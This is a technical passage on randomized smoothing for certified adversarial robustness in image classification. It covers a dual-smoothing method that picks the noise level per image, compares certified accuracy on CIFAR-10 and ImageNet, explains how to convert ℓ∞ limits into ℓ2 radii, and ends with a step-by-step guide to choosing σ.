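The σ that gives the largest certified radius varies considerably between images, but certifying each image at several levels and keeping the largest radius invalidates the guarantee. The attacker's version of the image might have its largest radius at another σ. A different smoothed classifier would then label it, and the proof does not connect the two classifiers. The same problem arises when an attacker manipulates a conditional network's estimate of the noise level.

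Sun and colleagues show that σ may vary between inputs as long as it is constant near each one. If the rule for choosing σ gives the same value everywhere within a distance R_σ of x, and smoothing at that value certifies the label of x within R_c, then the label holds within the smaller of the two distances. Every input inside that smaller ball gets the same σ, so a single ordinary smoothed classifier labels them all, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to it. The values of σ outside that ball don't affect the guarantee.

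It remains to prove that the choice of σ is constant nearby. Sun and colleagues do this with smoothing again, treating the choice as a classification problem whose classes are the candidate levels 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0:

1. A small network, the estimator, votes on the level over noisy copies of the image. Its own noise is fixed at 1.0, the largest candidate, so that the ceiling on R_σ does not limit the final radius.
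2. The main classifier votes on the label over fresh copies at the chosen level.
3. Each vote gets half of the allowed error probability α, and the final radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c.

Halving α costs almost nothing. For a class with 99% of 100,000 votes at σ = 1.0, the radius drops from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the estimator, they certify every training image at each candidate noise level, using only 100 noisy copies, and set each level's target probability in proportion to exp(R), where R is the certified radius at that level. An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels gets targets of 14%, 71% and 14%. One with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 gets 32%, 36% and 32%, because the radii are so similar that a wrong choice hardly matters. They then fine-tune the main classifier on images with noise at the estimated levels. Computing the radii took 6 hours on one graphics processor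 for CIFAR-10 but about 5,400 processor-hours for ImageNet.

They compare against an earlier method, Jeong and Shin's multiscale smoothing, which tries the noise levels in turn and uses the largest one that certifies the image. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, alongside the best fixed σ at each radius from the previous table.

| Method | r = 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
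| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 7.9% | 5.3% |
| Dual smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| Best fixed σ for that radius | 86.6% | 57.0% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 7.3% | 4.9% |

Dual smoothing beats the multiscale method by 6.1 percentage points of certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 5.7 at 0.75, which Sun and colleagues report as relative gains of 15.6% and 20.0%. It loses by 6.0 points at radius 0, probably because its estimator aims for the largest radius and so sends some images to a heavy noise level at which the main classifier gets them wrong. The multiscale method falls back to a lower level when the vote at a higher one is unclear. Certifying an image takes 22.6 seconds on average with dual smoothing and 14.1 with ordinary smoothing. The multiscale method averages 20.2 seconds but can take 42.

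The last row weakens the case for either method. A fixed σ of 0.5, with no fine-tuning, is more accurate than dual smoothing at radii 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, though it certifies nothing beyond 1.6, where dual smoothing still certifies a few per cent of images. On ImageNet, fixed σ = 0.5 also beats dual smoothing at every listed radius up to 1.5. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing certifies 17.0%, less than both a fixed σ of 1.0 (24.0%) and the multiscale method (25.2%). So a per-image σ is worthwhile mainly when one system has to cover both small and very large radii. Otherwise, improving the training seems to help more. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains the base classifier on perturbations that fool the smoothed one, certifies 63.4% at radius 0.5 in the comparison by Hedayatnia and colleagues, well above the 45.3% here.

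The choice of candidate noise levels also affects accuracy. In a test without fine-tuning, adding 0.75 as a fourth candidate lowered accuracy at all eleven radii, perhaps because four levels were harder for the estimator to distinguish. Using only 0.25 and 0.5 gave 78.4% clean accuracy, 4.9 points more than a fixed σ of 0.5, while losing at most 2.7 points at the other radii up to 1.5. This is the most attractive setting in the paper for an engineer who needs radii up to about 1.5.

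### Converting a pixel limit into a radius

Many requirements set an ℓ∞ limit, such as 8/255 per pixel value, but smoothing with Gaussian noise certifies ℓ2 distances. The certified radius therefore has to be at least ε√d, the ℓ2 length of the largest change that a limit of ε allows across d pixel values. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this is 1.74. In the table by Sun and colleagues, only σ = 1.0 reaches that radius, where it certifies about 7% of images, and its clean accuracy is 48%. Hou and Liu's adversarially trained network had 84% clean accuracy and 31% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit, but without a certified guarantee.

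Certifying a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1, which needs σ above 1.9 with 10,000 noisy copies. Changing the type of noise doesn't avoid this problem. Yang, Duan and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that still distinguishes its inputs, any method using only the class probabilities under noise is limited to an ℓ∞ radius of order 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. Adversarial training is the better choice for protection against ℓ∞ changes of the usual size, although its robustness is tested empirically rather than certified.

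Higher resolution allows a larger ℓ2 radius. Averaging each 2 × 2 block of pixels halves the standard deviation of the noise, so a classifier that works at noise level σ on small images also works at 2σ on images with twice the width and height if it averages the blocks first. Its radius also doubles, but that is the same change per pixel when spread over four times as many pixels.

### Picking σ from the required radius

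1. State the required radius r in the ℓ2 norm, on the scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Multiply an ℓ∞ limit by √d.
2. Fix n by the time available per image and rule out every σ below r divided by the ceiling factor, which is r/3.2 for 10,000 copies. Radius 1 needs σ above 0.31.
3. Start at σ = r/2. In the results of Cohen and colleagues and of Sun and colleagues, on both datasets, this was the best level or within one point of it wherever they tested it. An image then needs a lower bound of 97.7% on its vote.
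4. Train the base classifier with the same type of noise at the same σ. With a denoiser in front, fine-tune the classifier on denoised pictures at that σ.
5. Repeat for one level on each side, such as r/3 and r. A stronger classifier keeps its votes near 100% under more noise and tends to favour the smaller σ.
6. Certify several hundred validation images at each level, and record certified accuracy at r and at zero. If attacks are expected on only a share q of inputs, choose the level with the highest (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × certified accuracy at r.
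7. If the application has several radii, repeat step 6 for each. Consider a per-image σ only if no fixed level is acceptable at all of them, and compare it with the best fixed level as well as with other per-image methods.
8. Certify the test images once, at the chosen σ. Never report, image by image, the largest radius found over several levels.
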